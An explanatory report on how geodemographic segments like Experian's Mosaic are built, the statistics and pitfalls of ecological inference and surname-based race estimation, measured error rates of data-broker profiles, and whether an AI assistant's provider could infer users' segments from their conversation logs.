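# Inferring the demographic segments of AI assistant users from their conversations

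## How household segmentation works and what an assistant's logs record

Market segmentation divides a population into groups with similar characteristics so that an organisation can plan its advertising or services for each group. Geodemographic segmentation does this with census, property and commercial data about addresses. It relies on the fact that people with similar incomes, ages and family situations tend to live near one another. According to its *Acorn Technical Guide* (2023), the British data company CACI sold the first commercial product of this kind, Acorn, more than forty years ago. The credit-reference company Experian sells a rival product, Mosaic, with versions for Britain, the United States and other countries.

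Both products sort households into segments, which are named groups that marketers and planners treat as alike based on several traits at once. A segment is therefore more specific than an age band or an income bracket. In Britain, for example, Experian (2025) uses the name Greenfield Dreamers for thriving families with children who own larger homes on recently built developments.

People ask AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT about work, money, health and family. The provider keeps a conversation log, which contains the text and usage records such as time, device and general location. A company with such logs might try to work out each user's segment from them. This would be a form of attribute inference, the prediction of traits that a person did not state.

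### How Experian makes Mosaic

Experian released the eighth British version of Mosaic in July 2025. The British edition of Experian's *What is Mosaic?* lists 18 groups, divided into 68 types. Experian rebuilt the American version in May 2026, and the American edition of *What is Mosaic?* describes 126 million households sorted into 19 groups and 70 types. Experian only outlines its method. CACI describes Acorn in more detail and regards the traditional procedure as broadly the same for all such products, so its guide fills in much of what Experian leaves out.

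Segmentation begins with a choice of inputs. For the British Mosaic, Experian combines data about people and households, data about properties (from the Land Registry, for example) and averages for postcodes, towns and regions, including figures from the 2021 census. Some of this comes from a marketing database of British adults' names and addresses, which the company fills from commercial data partners, public sources and its own credit bureau. The American version also uses data on car preferences, commuting, shopping, attitudes and media habits. CACI lists about forty variables that drive Acorn, including house values relative to the surrounding ten kilometres and the shares of residents who have a degree, claim Universal Credit (a British welfare benefit) or belong to each of four ethnic groups.

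Experian says that 74% of the inputs to the eighth British release are now at household level. Household data matters because an area average may not describe anyone who lives in the area. CACI gives the example of a census output area (a small unit for which the census office publishes figures) that contains both a street of retirement homes and some detached houses where wealthy younger couples live. The census figures combine the two groups, but CACI separates them using a list of more than 8,000 housing developments for older people.

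The 74% describes the scale of each figure, though, and not how Experian obtained it. Experian lists modelled data, which means estimates, among Mosaic's sources. Analysts derive rules from what they know about some people, for instance from surveys and consumer panels, and apply those rules to a larger population. A household-level input may therefore be an estimate, in which case the household's final type is an estimate based partly on other estimates.

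Next, Experian decides how much weight to give each input. It anchors the American Mosaic in affluence and life stage, which it considers the strongest predictors of what people buy, and it reassessed the weights for the 2026 rebuild. Changing the weights can move a household to another segment even if its own data stays the same. Suppose three households are scored from 0 to 10 on affluence and on how urban their surroundings are. Household A scores 8 and 2, B scores 8 and 9, and C scores 3 and 2. A and B differ by 7 points on surroundings, and A and C differ by 5 points on affluence, so A is closer to C. If affluence counts double, the gap between A and C grows to 10, and A is closer to B.

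Once the inputs and weights are set, software looks for clusters. In CACI's account, each postcode's characteristics become a list of numbers, which gives its position in a space with one dimension per variable. Similar postcodes lie near one another, and dense groups of points become the segments. With forty or so dimensions, this method starts to fail because the points are so spread out that the distances between them are all nearly the same. CACI therefore uses deep learning to map the points in fewer dimensions, then runs an ordinary clustering method on the map. Experian's *Citizen Insight, Segmentation (Mosaic) & Visualisation* (2025) states a similar goal for the custom segments that Experian builds for public bodies, which is that households should be "as similar as possible to one another" within a segment and as different as possible from those in other segments.

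The number of clusters is partly a matter of convenience. CACI divides the same country into 7 categories, 22 groups, 65 types and 282 micro-segments, and clients use whichever level suits them.

Analysts then look at who is in each cluster and write a name and a description. Experian's British group names include Lavish Lifestyles, Pension Prosperity, Value-seeking Families and Youthful Independence. Experian's *New Beginnings* (2025), a profile sheet for young households in recently built homes, lists three supermarkets, a second-hand car, exercise once a week and a likelihood of fitting solar panels. The portraits in Leeds Observatory's *Introduction to Experian Mosaic customer segmentation*, which come from an older release, extend to smoking, drinking, recycling and fear of crime. These details come largely from surveys and other datasets that the company matches to the segments afterwards.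 Experian's 2019 product guide, *Mosaic USA*, mentions more than 600 such variables. A portrait therefore adds a second inference to the first, because the household only probably belongs to the segment, and people in that segment only often shop at a given supermarket.

CACI defines its Acorn types separately from assigning households to them, so that it can use data that exist only for England or only for Scotland and treat awkward cases differently. It allocates some prisons and student halls by hand, and uses a regression model for estates built after the census. Acorn's labels apply to whole postcodes, which have a median of 13 households, so next-door neighbours normally share one. Experian assigns a Mosaic type to every household in the United Kingdom and says that the eighth release can distinguish neighbours in the same postcode. Members of the public can look up a postcode's type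 on Experian's website, where the company warns that "some things will be right, and some will not!" Experian says that Truthset, a data-testing firm, ranked its American data first for demographic accuracy, but a ranking does not give an error rate.

The labels also go out of date as people move, retire or have children. Experian rescores American households every month, refreshes the model every two to four years and rebuilds the whole system roughly every ten years, in step with the census. A rebuild replaces the old clusters, and Experian warns clients that the old and new segments don't match one-to-one and that even a group with a similar name may contain different households. The previous American version stays on sale to advertisers until February 2027 and as a data field until August 2027. In the meantime, one household can carry two labels from the same company without either being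 wrong, because the boundaries between segments depend on Experian's choice of inputs, weights and method.

### How a client reads a segment

A client typically sends Experian its own list of customers or residents. Experian cleans the list, removes duplicates and adds information from its British consumer file, which covers 52 million individuals in 30 million households. It then returns the records with a segment attached to each. Advertisers can also skip the list and buy a ready-made audience, such as Upmarket Commuters, through a media company. Public bodies use the same data for planning. The West Midlands Combined Authority, a regional transport and housing body, worked with Experian to build eight travel segments from 3,500 interviews and Mosaic data. Much of the appeal of segmentation is that it lets planners apply a few thousand interviews to a whole region.

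To see what is distinctive about a segment, a client reads its index scores. The formula is simple:

index = (share of the segment with a characteristic ÷ share of the whole population with it) × 100

A score of 100 means the segment matches the average. Experian gives the example of the American type A01 in 2019, when 25.50% of its households lived in homes worth between $500,000 and $749,000, compared with 8.56% of all households. Dividing the first figure by the second and multiplying by 100 gives a score of 298, so an A01 household was almost three times as likely as the average household to live in such a home.

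The same figures mean that about three quarters of A01 households did not live in such a home, so a client who assumed they all did would be wrong about most of them. This is the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that what holds for a group on average holds for each member. Even with a high index, a trait can be rare in a segment. If 1% of the population owns a boat and a segment scores 300 for boats, 97% of the segment has no boat.

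Index scores work for places as well. Experian (2015) profiled Kew, a ward in Sefton in north-west England, and placed 718 of 5,017 records in a group called Family Basics. That is 14.31%, against 6.08% in the comparison area, giving an index of 235. A council could reasonably put a family service in Kew on that evidence. But it would have little idea which homes to visit without the household labels, and using those brings back the problem of the A01 homes.

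### What an assistant's provider holds

OpenAI, for example, collects account information such as name, contact details, date of birth, payment information and transaction history, according to the September 2026 version of its *US privacy policy*. It also collects prompts, any files, images, audio or video that users upload, and data from other services they connect. It logs the internet address, browser, time zone, features in use, and the date and time of each request. It also records the device's name and operating system and works out a general location from the internet address. Users can choose to share a precise location or their address book. On the Free and Go plans, OpenAI also records which advertisements people view or engage with, and it can receive information from advertisers about purchases. The policy does not apply to content that OpenAI processes for business customers.

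Besides storing conversations, ChatGPT has a newer feature that carries details from one conversation to the next, which OpenAI describes in *Memory in ChatGPT*. It can draw on past chats, facts that users asked ChatGPT to remember, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. The current version also continually updates a summary of relevant context. Users can correct or delete what the feature stores, but deleting a conversation does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it.

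The software developer Simon Willison published a real example in May 2025, under the username simonw (2025). Willison explained that ChatGPT at the time kept a detailed summary of a user's earlier conversations, inserted it at the start of each new one, and would print it in response to a suitable request. The usage section listed Willison's country, phone model, subscription plan, local hour, number of active days in the past month, account age (237 weeks) and average message length (3,957, presumably in characters). The written part described Willison's occupation, home town, business, hobbies and interest in politics, with rough dates for when each had come up.

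This example comes from one user who writes a great deal, so most people's summaries are probably thinner. It is also a model's printout, which is weaker evidence than a company document, and it contains an impossible entry of two active days in the last one day. OpenAI has since changed the system. Still, the example gives a fair idea of how much a provider could hold about a frequent user. Several of the things Experian estimates from an address appeared in it explicitly because the user had mentioned them.

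OpenAI already estimates one demographic trait, which is whether a user is under 18. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, its system uses signals such as the general topics of conversation, the times of day the person uses ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. The estimate can override the date of birth the user gave. Accounts placed under 18 get extra protections and no advertisements. OpenAI acknowledges that the prediction "is not perfect", and misjudged adults can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document. OpenAI's privacy policy states that the company does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about users, but this does not rule out inferences from other personal data.

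### The two records side by side

| | Household file | Conversation log |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An address and a list of adults | An account |
| Who is in it | Nearly every household, whether or not it has dealt with the company | People who chose to use the service |
| Unit | A household or postcode | An account, usually one person |
| Contents | The same fields for everyone, some of them estimates | Free text that differs from user to user, plus usage data in a standard form |
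| Renewal | Monthly rescoring, with a census about every ten years | Every new message |
| Outside check | Census totals | No equivalent count of users |

The difference in who appears in the data matters most to anyone who wants to copy the method. When Experian reports that a type makes up 2% of households, it can compare its totals with a census. A provider that finds 2% of its users look like retired homeowners has learned something about its users but very little about retired homeowners, many of whom may never have opened the app.

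A question about pension rules in an assistant's log may come from a pensioner, a pensioner's daughter or a journalist. A household file shows which fields are blank, but a log that never mentions children could belong to a childless person or to a parent who uses the assistant only for spreadsheets. But people also tell assistants things that no property register contains, and a log can include a change of job or a new baby within days, well before the next census.

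A provider could use its logs to segment users in two ways, which are easy to confuse. The first is to cluster users by what the logs contain. Clustering software finds groups in almost any data, but these may reflect habits, such as programming or looking for recipes, with a mixture of ages and incomes in each group. The second is to predict each user's age, income, household and so on, then look up the existing segment that fits. This is attribute inference, and researchers can test it wherever they know the users' real attributes.

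Ten imaginary users, seven renters and three homeowners, can illustrate the standard scores that such tests report. A method correctly labels five of the renters but labels the other two as owners, along with the three actual owners. Precision is the share of people the method puts in a class who belong there, so it is 5 out of 5 for renters and 3 out of 5 for owners. Recall is the share of people who belong to a class whom the method puts there, so it is 5 out of 7 for renters and 3 out of 3 for owners. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.83 for renters and 0.75 for owners. Weighted F1 averages those scores in proportion to the size of each class, 0.7 × 0.83 + 0.3 × 0.75, or about 0.81. Judging whether that is good requires a baseline, the score of a simple rule. Always guessing "renter" gets seven people right without using their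 logs, compared with the method's eight, but its weighted F1 is only 0.58 because it never identifies an owner.

Researchers can measure whether segmentation works on conversation logs if they know some users' actual traits and compare their method with a sensible baseline. A full segment is harder to infer than a single trait because several traits must all be right.

If segments can be inferred accurately, it matters more whether people have agreed to be segmented. Households in Experian's file mostly did not supply their details for this purpose, and Experian obtained many of those details from third parties. Assistant users typed their messages themselves, but they did so to get an answer, and some of what they typed was about other people. The nearest existing use is personalised advertising, and OpenAI's rules on it differ by region. In the United States, OpenAI personalises advertisements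 for Free and Go users subject to their settings, while its *Europe privacy policy* makes the user's consent the legal basis.

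## What group statistics can say about one person

A company that uses figures about a postcode or town to label a household is making an ecological inference, which is an estimate about individuals based on figures that describe only groups or areas. ("Ecological" refers to the surroundings in which people live.) Most of the theory comes from sociologists and political scientists, who have census tables and election results for every district but can't see how any one person answered or voted. A provider that knows roughly where a user lives and looks up the local averages likewise has figures for the area but not for the user.

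### Why an area and its residents can point in opposite directions

The classic warning came in 1950 from the sociologist W. S. Robinson, whose *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* compared illiteracy and foreign birth in the 1930 United States census. Among the 97 million people aged ten and over, about 9.9% of the foreign-born were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of the native-born. Calculated person by person, the correlation was +0.118, which is weak but positive. A correlation runs from −1 to +1 and is positive when two traits tend to go together.

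Robinson then repeated the calculation with states in place of people, comparing the percentage of foreign-born residents in each state with the percentage of illiterate residents. The result was −0.526. States with more immigrants had less illiteracy, so anyone who had only the state figures would have concluded that immigrants read better than natives. (Te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian found in 2011 that Robinson had used the wrong state data. The corrected figure is −0.46, which has the same sign.)

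The reason is that immigrants tended to settle in states where the natives were unusually literate. Suppose an industrial state and a rural state each have 1,000 people. The industrial state has 300 immigrants, 10% of them illiterate, and 700 natives, 1% of them illiterate, for a total of 37 illiterate people. The rural state has 50 immigrants, 20% of them illiterate, and 950 natives, 8% of them illiterate, for a total of 86. Immigrants are more often illiterate than natives in both states, yet the state with six times as many immigrants has less than half as many illiterate people.

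An area's percentages come from its totals, and many different combinations of people can produce the same totals. Robinson put the relation into an equation, which in slightly rearranged form is:

area correlation = (individual correlation − w × average correlation within areas) ÷ (c₁ × c₂)

Here c₁ and c₂ measure how strongly each trait clusters by area, from 0 (spread evenly) to 1 (every area uniform), and w = √(1 − c₁²) × √(1 − c₂²). The area correlation is negative when the correlation within areas is strong enough that the subtracted term exceeds the individual correlation. Because the formula divides by two numbers below 1, the area correlation can also be much larger than the individual one. For the same population, Robinson found that the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 among individuals, 0.773 among states and 0.946 among the Census Bureau's nine groups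 of states.

Robinson concluded that area correlations cannot validly replace individual ones, but where people live can still be informative. Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009), in *Revisiting Robinson*, reanalysed the same census with a model that included both people and states. The states' mix of races and immigrants could not account for the large differences in illiteracy between them, and state laws that segregated schools had a strong effect, especially on Black residents. They also warn of an "individualistic fallacy", the mistake of ignoring where people live. This is part of the case for geodemographic segmentation, because an address can carry information that a list of personal traits leaves out.

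Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, describe how George Wallace, a segregationist third-party candidate in the 1968 American presidential election, did best in the North Carolina counties with larger Black populations. The extra votes came from white residents of those counties. In a survey from the time, only 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states reported voting for Wallace, so it would be wrong to infer from the county results that Black voters favoured him.

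The same thing could happen with AI assistants. Suppose retirement towns have many administrators in clinics and care homes who use assistants all day. A map would then show more assistant use in towns with more pensioners, even if no pensioner had ever used one.

### What totals can rule out

Some questions can be answered from area totals alone. In 1953, Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis described the method of bounds, showing that area totals always set a lowest and a highest possible value for a group, without any assumption about how people behave.

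Suppose that 100 adults live in a neighbourhood, that 30 of them are over 55, and that 60 of the 100 use an AI assistant. All 30 older adults could be among the users. Equally, all 60 users could be among the 70 younger adults. The share of over-55s who use an assistant may therefore be anything from 0 to 100%, and the totals say nothing about it. Now suppose that 90 of the 100 use one. Only ten people don't, and even if all ten are over 55, the other 20 older adults must be users. The share lies between 67% and 100%. In general, for a neighbourhood of N adults with G in the group and U users:

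lowest share = (U − (N − G)) ÷ G, or 0 if that is negative

highest share = U ÷ G, or 100% if that is larger

The bounds are narrow when nearly everyone in the area belongs to the group, or when nearly everyone (or nearly no one) has the trait. Otherwise they are often useless. Gary King's *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* (1997) gives the example of an Ohio legislative district with 55,054 Black adults, 25,706 other adults and 19,896 votes for the Democratic candidate. Black residents could have cast anywhere from none to all of those votes.

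Statistics for smaller areas narrow the range. Suppose the first neighbourhood, with its 30 older adults and 60 users, consists of two streets of 50 adults. One has 28 older adults and 10 users, and the other has 2 older adults and 50 users. Everyone on the second street is a user, including its 2 older adults, and at most 10 older adults on the first street can be users. So between 2 and 12 of the 30 older adults are users, or 7% to 40%, whereas the neighbourhood totals alone allowed anything from 0% to 100%. This is why it matters that Experian now has most of its inputs at household level, and why a location worked out from an internet address, which may cover a whole city, is such a poor starting point.

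Researchers have since narrowed the bounds by making mild assumptions. In *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification*, Jiang, King and colleagues allow a group's behaviour to change linearly with the make-up of its area. They tested the resulting bounds on 8,430 datasets for which they knew the true values. According to a summary by PoliSciData, a website about political science data, 88% of the datasets met the conditions for the new bounds, which were about 44% narrower on average and still contained the true value about 99% of the time.

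### King's model and its critics

Many users of area data want one number rather than a range. The usual way to get it is ecological regression, which Leo Goodman described in 1953. For each area, an analyst plots the share of people with the trait against the group's share of the population. The analyst then fits a straight line through the points and extends it to estimate how common the trait would be in an area where everyone belonged to the group. The method works if group members behave the same way on average wherever they live, which Goodman warned against assuming.

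If the assumption fails, the line can give impossible estimates. King reports that an expert witness in a federal trial about Ohio's electoral districts used a version of this method and estimated that 109.63% of Black voters in one district had supported the Democratic candidate. Of the witness's 23 district estimates, 13 were above 100%. King worried more about the other ten, which looked plausible but might have been just as wrong.

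King's model combines the regression with the bounds. In the neighbourhood with 60 users, let a be the share of the 30 older adults who use an assistant and b the share of the 70 younger ones. Then 30a + 70b = 60, so if no older adults use one, 86% of younger adults do, and if all the older adults do, 43% of younger ones do. The possible pairs of a and b form a line, and every area has its own. King assumes that the true pairs from all the areas come from one bell-shaped distribution, cut off at 0 and 100%, and estimates its shape from all the areas together. For an area with wide bounds, the estimate then falls on the part of its line that the other areas make most likely, and no estimate can fall outside an area's bounds.

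The basic model assumes that the pairs form one cluster, that a group's behaviour does not depend systematically on its share of the area, and that areas do not influence their neighbours. King argues that the model often still works when the second assumption fails, and he supplies diagnostic tests and extensions for when it does not. Louisiana records turnout by race, which allowed a check of King's estimates of Black turnout in 3,262 precincts. The estimates were close to the truth in almost all of them, and the precincts with large errors had very few Black voters.

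In *On “Solutions” to the Ecological Inference Problem* (2009), a review first published in 1998, Freedman, Klein and colleagues tested King's method on other data with known answers and got much worse results. The estimates were far from the truth and similar to those of ordinary ecological regression, and the diagnostics were unreliable. A cruder rule, the neighbourhood model, did better. It assumes that everyone in an area behaves alike, so if 100 of a precinct's 500 voters are Hispanic and a candidate gets 90 votes, it attributes a fifth of those votes, or 18, to Hispanic voters. In *The Future of Ecological Inference Research* (1999), King welcomed the critique but accused the reviewers of misrepresentation. Freedman, Klein and colleagues replied in *Rejoinder to King* (2009) that his method works when its assumptions hold, but that its diagnostics can't show whether they do.

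Later evidence supports the critics' caution. Kuriwaki and McCartan tested old and new methods on real voting data for which they had the true answers, and every method tended to exaggerate how differently racial groups vote, partly because voters in heavily Black neighbourhoods had too much influence on the estimate for Black voters in general. They also state that all such methods need a group's average behaviour not to vary with its share of the local population, once the analyst has allowed for measured differences between areas. Estimating the habits of all pensioners from areas full of retirement homes would probably break this condition.

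A company also relies on the neighbourhood model when it gives a whole postcode one label and treats each resident accordingly. The model can perform well, as it did in the review, but in North Carolina in 1968 it would have implied that Black voters supported Wallace as much as their white neighbours did.

### Combining an area with evidence about a person

All of these methods estimate a rate for a group. Even if an analyst knew that exactly 40% of a neighbourhood's over-55s use an assistant, they would not know whether a particular 60-year-old does. Finding out requires evidence about that person, and Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine it with what is known about the area.

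Suppose that 70% of the adults in a postcode have high incomes, and that an adult from the postcode asks an assistant a kind of question that 20% of high-income people and 10% of others ask. Among 100 adults in the postcode, 14 of the 70 with high incomes and 3 of the other 30 will ask it. Since 14 of those 17 people have high incomes, the question raises the estimated probability that this person has a high income from 70% to 82%.

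This is quicker to calculate with odds. Multiplying odds of 70 to 30 by 2 gives 140 to 30, or about 82%. The 2 is the likelihood ratio, 20% divided by 10%, and the result depends on the two percentages only through this ratio.

The gain is modest. The analyst would guess "high income" both before and after seeing the question, and that guess would be wrong for 18% of the people in that postcode who ask it. In a postcode where 30% of adults have high incomes, the same question raises the estimate only to 46%, so the best guess is still "not high income". Two people who type identical words can therefore get opposite labels because of where they live. To change the guess in the richer postcode, the analyst would need a question less than 3/7 as common among high-income people as among others.

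The ratios for the questions in a log can be multiplied together only if the questions are independent within each income group, meaning that a high-income person who has asked one is no more likely than other high-income people to ask the next. If the questions are independent, two with a ratio of 2 each would raise the estimate from 70% to 90%, and ten would raise it above 99.9%. But someone who asks ten questions about school fees in an evening has one concern, and has perhaps supplied one piece of evidence. An analyst who multiplied all ten ratios would be almost certain on very little evidence, and this error gets worse the more someone talks to an assistant about one subject.

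These errors accumulate across the traits that define a segment. If an analyst is 82% sure of each of three traits and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 55%. The chance would be somewhat higher for related traits, such as income and home ownership.

Errors also matter more for some purposes than for others. If 1,000 users each have an 82% chance of having a high income, about 820 of them probably do, and an advertiser can plan a campaign on that figure without knowing which ones. But if a company labels all 1,000 as high-income and uses the label to make decisions about each person, about 180 of those decisions will probably rest on a wrong label.

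### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) estimates a person's race or ethnicity from their surname and home address. Marc Elliott and colleagues introduced it in 2009 for health data. Much like the income example, it combines a fact about the person (the surname) with a fact about the place. It is a useful precedent because regulators and researchers use it widely and have measured its errors.

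American law generally forbids lenders to ask about race, except on mortgage applications, so a regulator that suspects a car lender of overcharging Black customers has no record of who they are. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces fair-lending law, explained how it used BISG to fill this gap in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014). The CFPB first looks up the surname in a list from the 2000 census, which gives the racial make-up of 151,671 surnames. For Smith, 73% of people are non-Hispanic white. It then matches the address to a small census area and updates the surname figure with Bayes' rule:

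P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) ÷ the sum of the same product over all races

P(area | race) is the share of a racial group's national population that lives in the area, not the group's share of the area's population. Suppose that 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group A and 40% to group B, and that one in 10,000 of the country's A adults and five in 10,000 of its B adults live in a certain area. The products are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for A and 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 for B, so adding the address to the surname raises the estimate for B from 40% to 2.0 ÷ 2.6, or 77%.

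The formula is valid only if surname and area are independent within each race, which is often untrue. For example, the census list puts people with Vietnamese and Indian surnames in a single category for Asians and Pacific Islanders, although they may live in quite different neighbourhoods.

The CFPB tested the method on mortgage applicants, who report their race. It dropped 12% of the 216,798 applications, nearly all because the surname was not on the list. For the remaining 190,435, the correlation between the BISG probability and the reported group was 0.83 for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, 0.81 for Hispanic, 0.77 for white and 0.70 for Black applicants. For Black applicants, the correlation was only 0.40 using the surname alone and 0.58 using the area alone. The method was nearly useless for American Indian and multiracial applicants, with correlations of 0.06 and 0.05. Zhang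 (2018), in *Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies*, also found that BISG beat the simpler methods on mortgage data.

These correlations are high for a method that uses only two facts, but the errors for individuals are still large. Some analysts label a person Hispanic if the BISG probability is at least 80%. The CFPB calculated that this rule would count 8,314 Hispanic applicants, 25% fewer than the 11,073 who had reported being Hispanic. Its precision was 87% and its recall 65%. More than one in seven Hispanic applicants had a probability below 10%, so no sensible cut-off would have found them.

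The CFPB adds up the probabilities, so two people who each have a 50% chance of belonging to a group count as one member. This method overestimated the number of Hispanic applicants by only 4%. A rule that counts people as members only if their probability is at least 80% discards the uncertainty, and so does a company that assigns a household a single segment.

Even estimates for a whole group can be wrong, and the direction of the error depends on who is in the group. The CFPB's method estimated that 7.5% of mortgage applicants were Black, when 6.2% had reported being Black, probably because it starts from figures for the whole population and mortgage applicants are not typical of it. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez (2026), in *Imputing Race*, found the opposite error among small-business owners. They compared BISG and six other methods on 267,212 pandemic relief loans whose recipients had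 stated their race, and every method counted too few Black owners and too many white ones.

They also estimated racial gaps in how often owners borrowed from online fintech lenders. Some methods exaggerated the gaps, some understated them, and some reversed them, showing the wrong group at a disadvantage. The methods that classified individuals best did not necessarily get the gaps right, and two newer machine-learning methods usually did worse than simpler ones. Accuracy on individuals is therefore a poor guide to whether group estimates are right.

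### What a transfer to conversation logs would need

BISG works as well as it does because the census supplies most of the data it needs. Anyone combining area data with an assistant's logs would have to find substitutes.

The method needs a link between each user and a population whose make-up is known. For BISG this link is the home address, and the CFPB throws out any record that it can place only in a city or state. The general location in an assistant's log is normally no more precise than that. Some accounts have a billing address or a precise location, but many free ones have neither, so many users can't be linked. Those who can be may be unusual. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, make a similar point about Google's advertising system, which leaves some users' gender as "unknown". People without a label are more likely to be non-binary or to have left few traces online,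 which is associated with lower social and economic status.

The users must also be typical of their area, or the analyst must know how they differ. This condition also fails for logs, because people choose whether to use an assistant. Suppose that in the postcode where 70% of adults have high incomes, half of the high-income adults use the assistant and a quarter of the others do. Then 35 of every 42.5 users, or 82%, have high incomes. If the analyst starts from 70%, every later estimate will be too low. The analyst can't detect this error from the logs, because they contain no non-users. A provider could probably do better by surveying its own users and starting from their incomes, but it would then be doing attribute inference from its own sample instead of using Experian's method.

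A likelihood ratio such as the "twice as common" in the income example has to be measured. The census has counted surnames by race for about 90% of the American population, but no comparable count exists for questions to assistants. Logs alone aren't enough, because they seldom show what users earn. With funding and users' consent, a provider could get the figures by surveying a sample of users and looking at their chats. It would also have to measure how often topics occur together, to avoid counting the same concern more than once.

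Those figures must also stay accurate long enough to be useful. The CFPB applied surname data from 2000 to loans from 2011 and 2012 and still got good results, because the link between surnames and race changes slowly. People's questions to an assistant change with the news, the tax calendar and each new feature, and the mix of users changes as more people adopt it, so the figures have to be measured repeatedly. For example, if early users with a certain habit were mostly well paid and later ones are not, the old ratio will overstate how many of the newcomers are well paid.

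Finally, the analyst must check the results against true answers. The CFPB could do this because mortgage applicants state their race. A provider has a date of birth for many accounts, so it can check age if users entered it honestly, but it usually has no record of income, household or home ownership. Some users mention these things, though people who discuss their salary with an assistant may differ from those who don't. A better check is to ask people for both their chat histories and their demographic details, as some researchers have done, but the results then describe the kind of person who agrees to share their chats.

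## How often commercial segments are right about known people

A company usually buys segments to learn something it doesn't know about people, so it can rarely tell whether the segments are right. Researchers can check by comparing the segments with what the same people have reported about themselves. Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019), in *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?*, did this for more than 90 segments from 19 data brokers, companies that gather personal data from many sources and sell it.

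These segments are simpler than Mosaic's and rely on different evidence. Brokers use cookies, small files that websites leave in a visitor's browser, to record which sites the browser visits. They then guess who is using it, reasoning, for example, that a visitor to beauty sites is probably female and a visitor to retirement sites is probably older. Advertisers buy the results as ready-made audiences, such as men aged 25 to 35, without seeing how the broker arrived at them.

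### Tests of bought audiences

In early 2016 the researchers asked six advertising platforms to run a charity campaign of 100,000 advertisements aimed at Australian men aged 25 to 54. Each platform chose its own data and websites. Nielsen, an audience-measurement company, then checked who had seen the advertisements, using its own panel and data from Facebook. On average, 59% of the advertisements reached the target group, and the platforms ranged from 40% to 72%. This group makes up about 26.5% of internet users, so the platforms did 2.2 times as well as random selection.

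The platforms' software also chose where to place the advertisements, so the campaign doesn't show how accurate the brokers' labels were. To test the labels alone, the researchers took browsers that brokers had already labelled and matched them to members of the Pureprofile survey panel, who had stated their age, sex and interests. The table gives each label's precision (how often it was right), averaged over the brokers, next to the share of the general population who fit it.

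| Label | Correct | Share of population | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man aged 25–54 | 24.4% | 26.5% | 0.92 |
| Man | 42.3% | 50% | 0.85 |
| Aged 18–24 | 10.7% | 10% | 1.07 |
| Aged 25–34 | 25.7% | 18% | 1.43 |
| Aged 35–44 | 32.0% | 18% | 1.77 |
| Interested in sport | 87.4% | 67% | 1.30 |
| Interested in fitness | 82.1% | 48% | 1.71 |
| Interested in travel | 72.8% | 56% | 1.30 |

The age labels for people between 25 and 44 were better than chance but wrong about at least two thirds of the people who had them. The interest labels look much more accurate, partly because they are so broad. Anyone who played, followed, watched or wanted to read about any sport counted as interested in sport, and that covers two thirds of Australians.

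The labels for men did worse than chance, which is odd, since a broker with no information should match chance. Shared devices probably explain part of this. In households without children, 51.4% of the people labelled as men were men, compared with 37.2% in households with children, where more people may use the same computer. The baselines may also be too high. They describe the general population, so if most of the panel members the brokers labelled were women, guessing would also have scored below 50%. And most brokers could offer only a segment of men aged 25 to 44. Such men make up about 18% of internet users on the study's age figures, so 24.4% may be slightly better than chance. Either way, most of the people given these labels did not fit them.

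Advertisers also have to pay for the improvement in accuracy, which requires data, buying software and staff to run it. The researchers estimated that a thousand banner advertisements cost $4.20 with bought targeting and $1.67 without. Even at the charity campaign's 59% accuracy, every thousand banners that reach the intended men cost $7.12 with targeting, against $6.30 for banners shown at random. Targeting does save money on video advertisements, because they cost more to place. A thousand cost $18.90 with targeting and $11.98 without, which works out at $32 and $45 for every thousand that reach the intended men. If targeting improved accuracy by only 35%, the average for the single traits in the table, it would not save money on either format at those prices.

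Neumann told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that the profiles many brokers sold in 2024 were no better than those the researchers had measured eight years earlier.

### Whose profiles are wrong

The best broker in the 2019 study was right about 63% of the people it labelled as men, and the worst about 26%. But *Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (Neumann, Tucker and colleagues, 2024) reports five field tests with 15 brokers in which the choice of broker, including its profiling method, explained almost none of the variation in accuracy. Accuracy depends mainly on the person, and brokers differ in which people they can reach. People with higher incomes, or who lived in affluent areas, were more likely to have a profile and to have an accurate one, which the researchers link to how much time people spend online and how many devices they own. Occupation, race, gender and household type often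 mattered too, though this varied between countries.

*Data Deserts and Algorithmic Exclusion* (2023), the Marketing Science Institute's summary of a 2023 talk by Tucker, reports that wrong and missing predictions were more common among people of colour, especially Hispanic and Asian people.

Household files, which are closer to what Experian uses, have similar gaps. Ramiller, Song and colleagues compared commercial datasets on American households with the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. They concluded that researchers who rely on the commercial data may undercount low-income households, renters, young adults and people of colour, and may underestimate how often these groups move.

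Kaplan, Mislove and Sapieżyński (2022) explain part of the reason in *Measuring Biases in a Data Broker's Coverage*. People of lower social and economic status are less likely to own property or register to vote, so they are less likely to appear in the records that brokers collect. Businesses also use brokers to confirm customers' identities and run background checks, so a missing record can harm someone more than a badly chosen advertisement.

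An assistant's logs would probably have a similar weakness. The provider knows most about people who use the assistant every day, so the segments it infers will be least reliable for occasional users.

### What a neighbourhood adds

Richard Webber, who devised the first British geodemographic systems and once ran a division of Experian, is the strongest advocate of the view that an address adds to what a company knows about a person. In *Designing geodemographic classifications to meet contemporary business needs* (2004), he illustrates this view with unemployment in Liverpool in 1971.

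In that year 2.8% of the city's professionals and managers were unemployed, compared with 18.4% of its unskilled workers. Within each class, the rate depended heavily on the type of neighbourhood. Among unskilled workers it was about 6% in the leafy suburbs and about 31% in areas of large Victorian houses that landlords had split into flats. Among professionals and managers on inner-city council estates it was almost 7%, slightly higher than among unskilled workers in the suburbs. Knowing both a person's class and their neighbourhood would therefore make it possible to predict unemployment much better than knowing only one.

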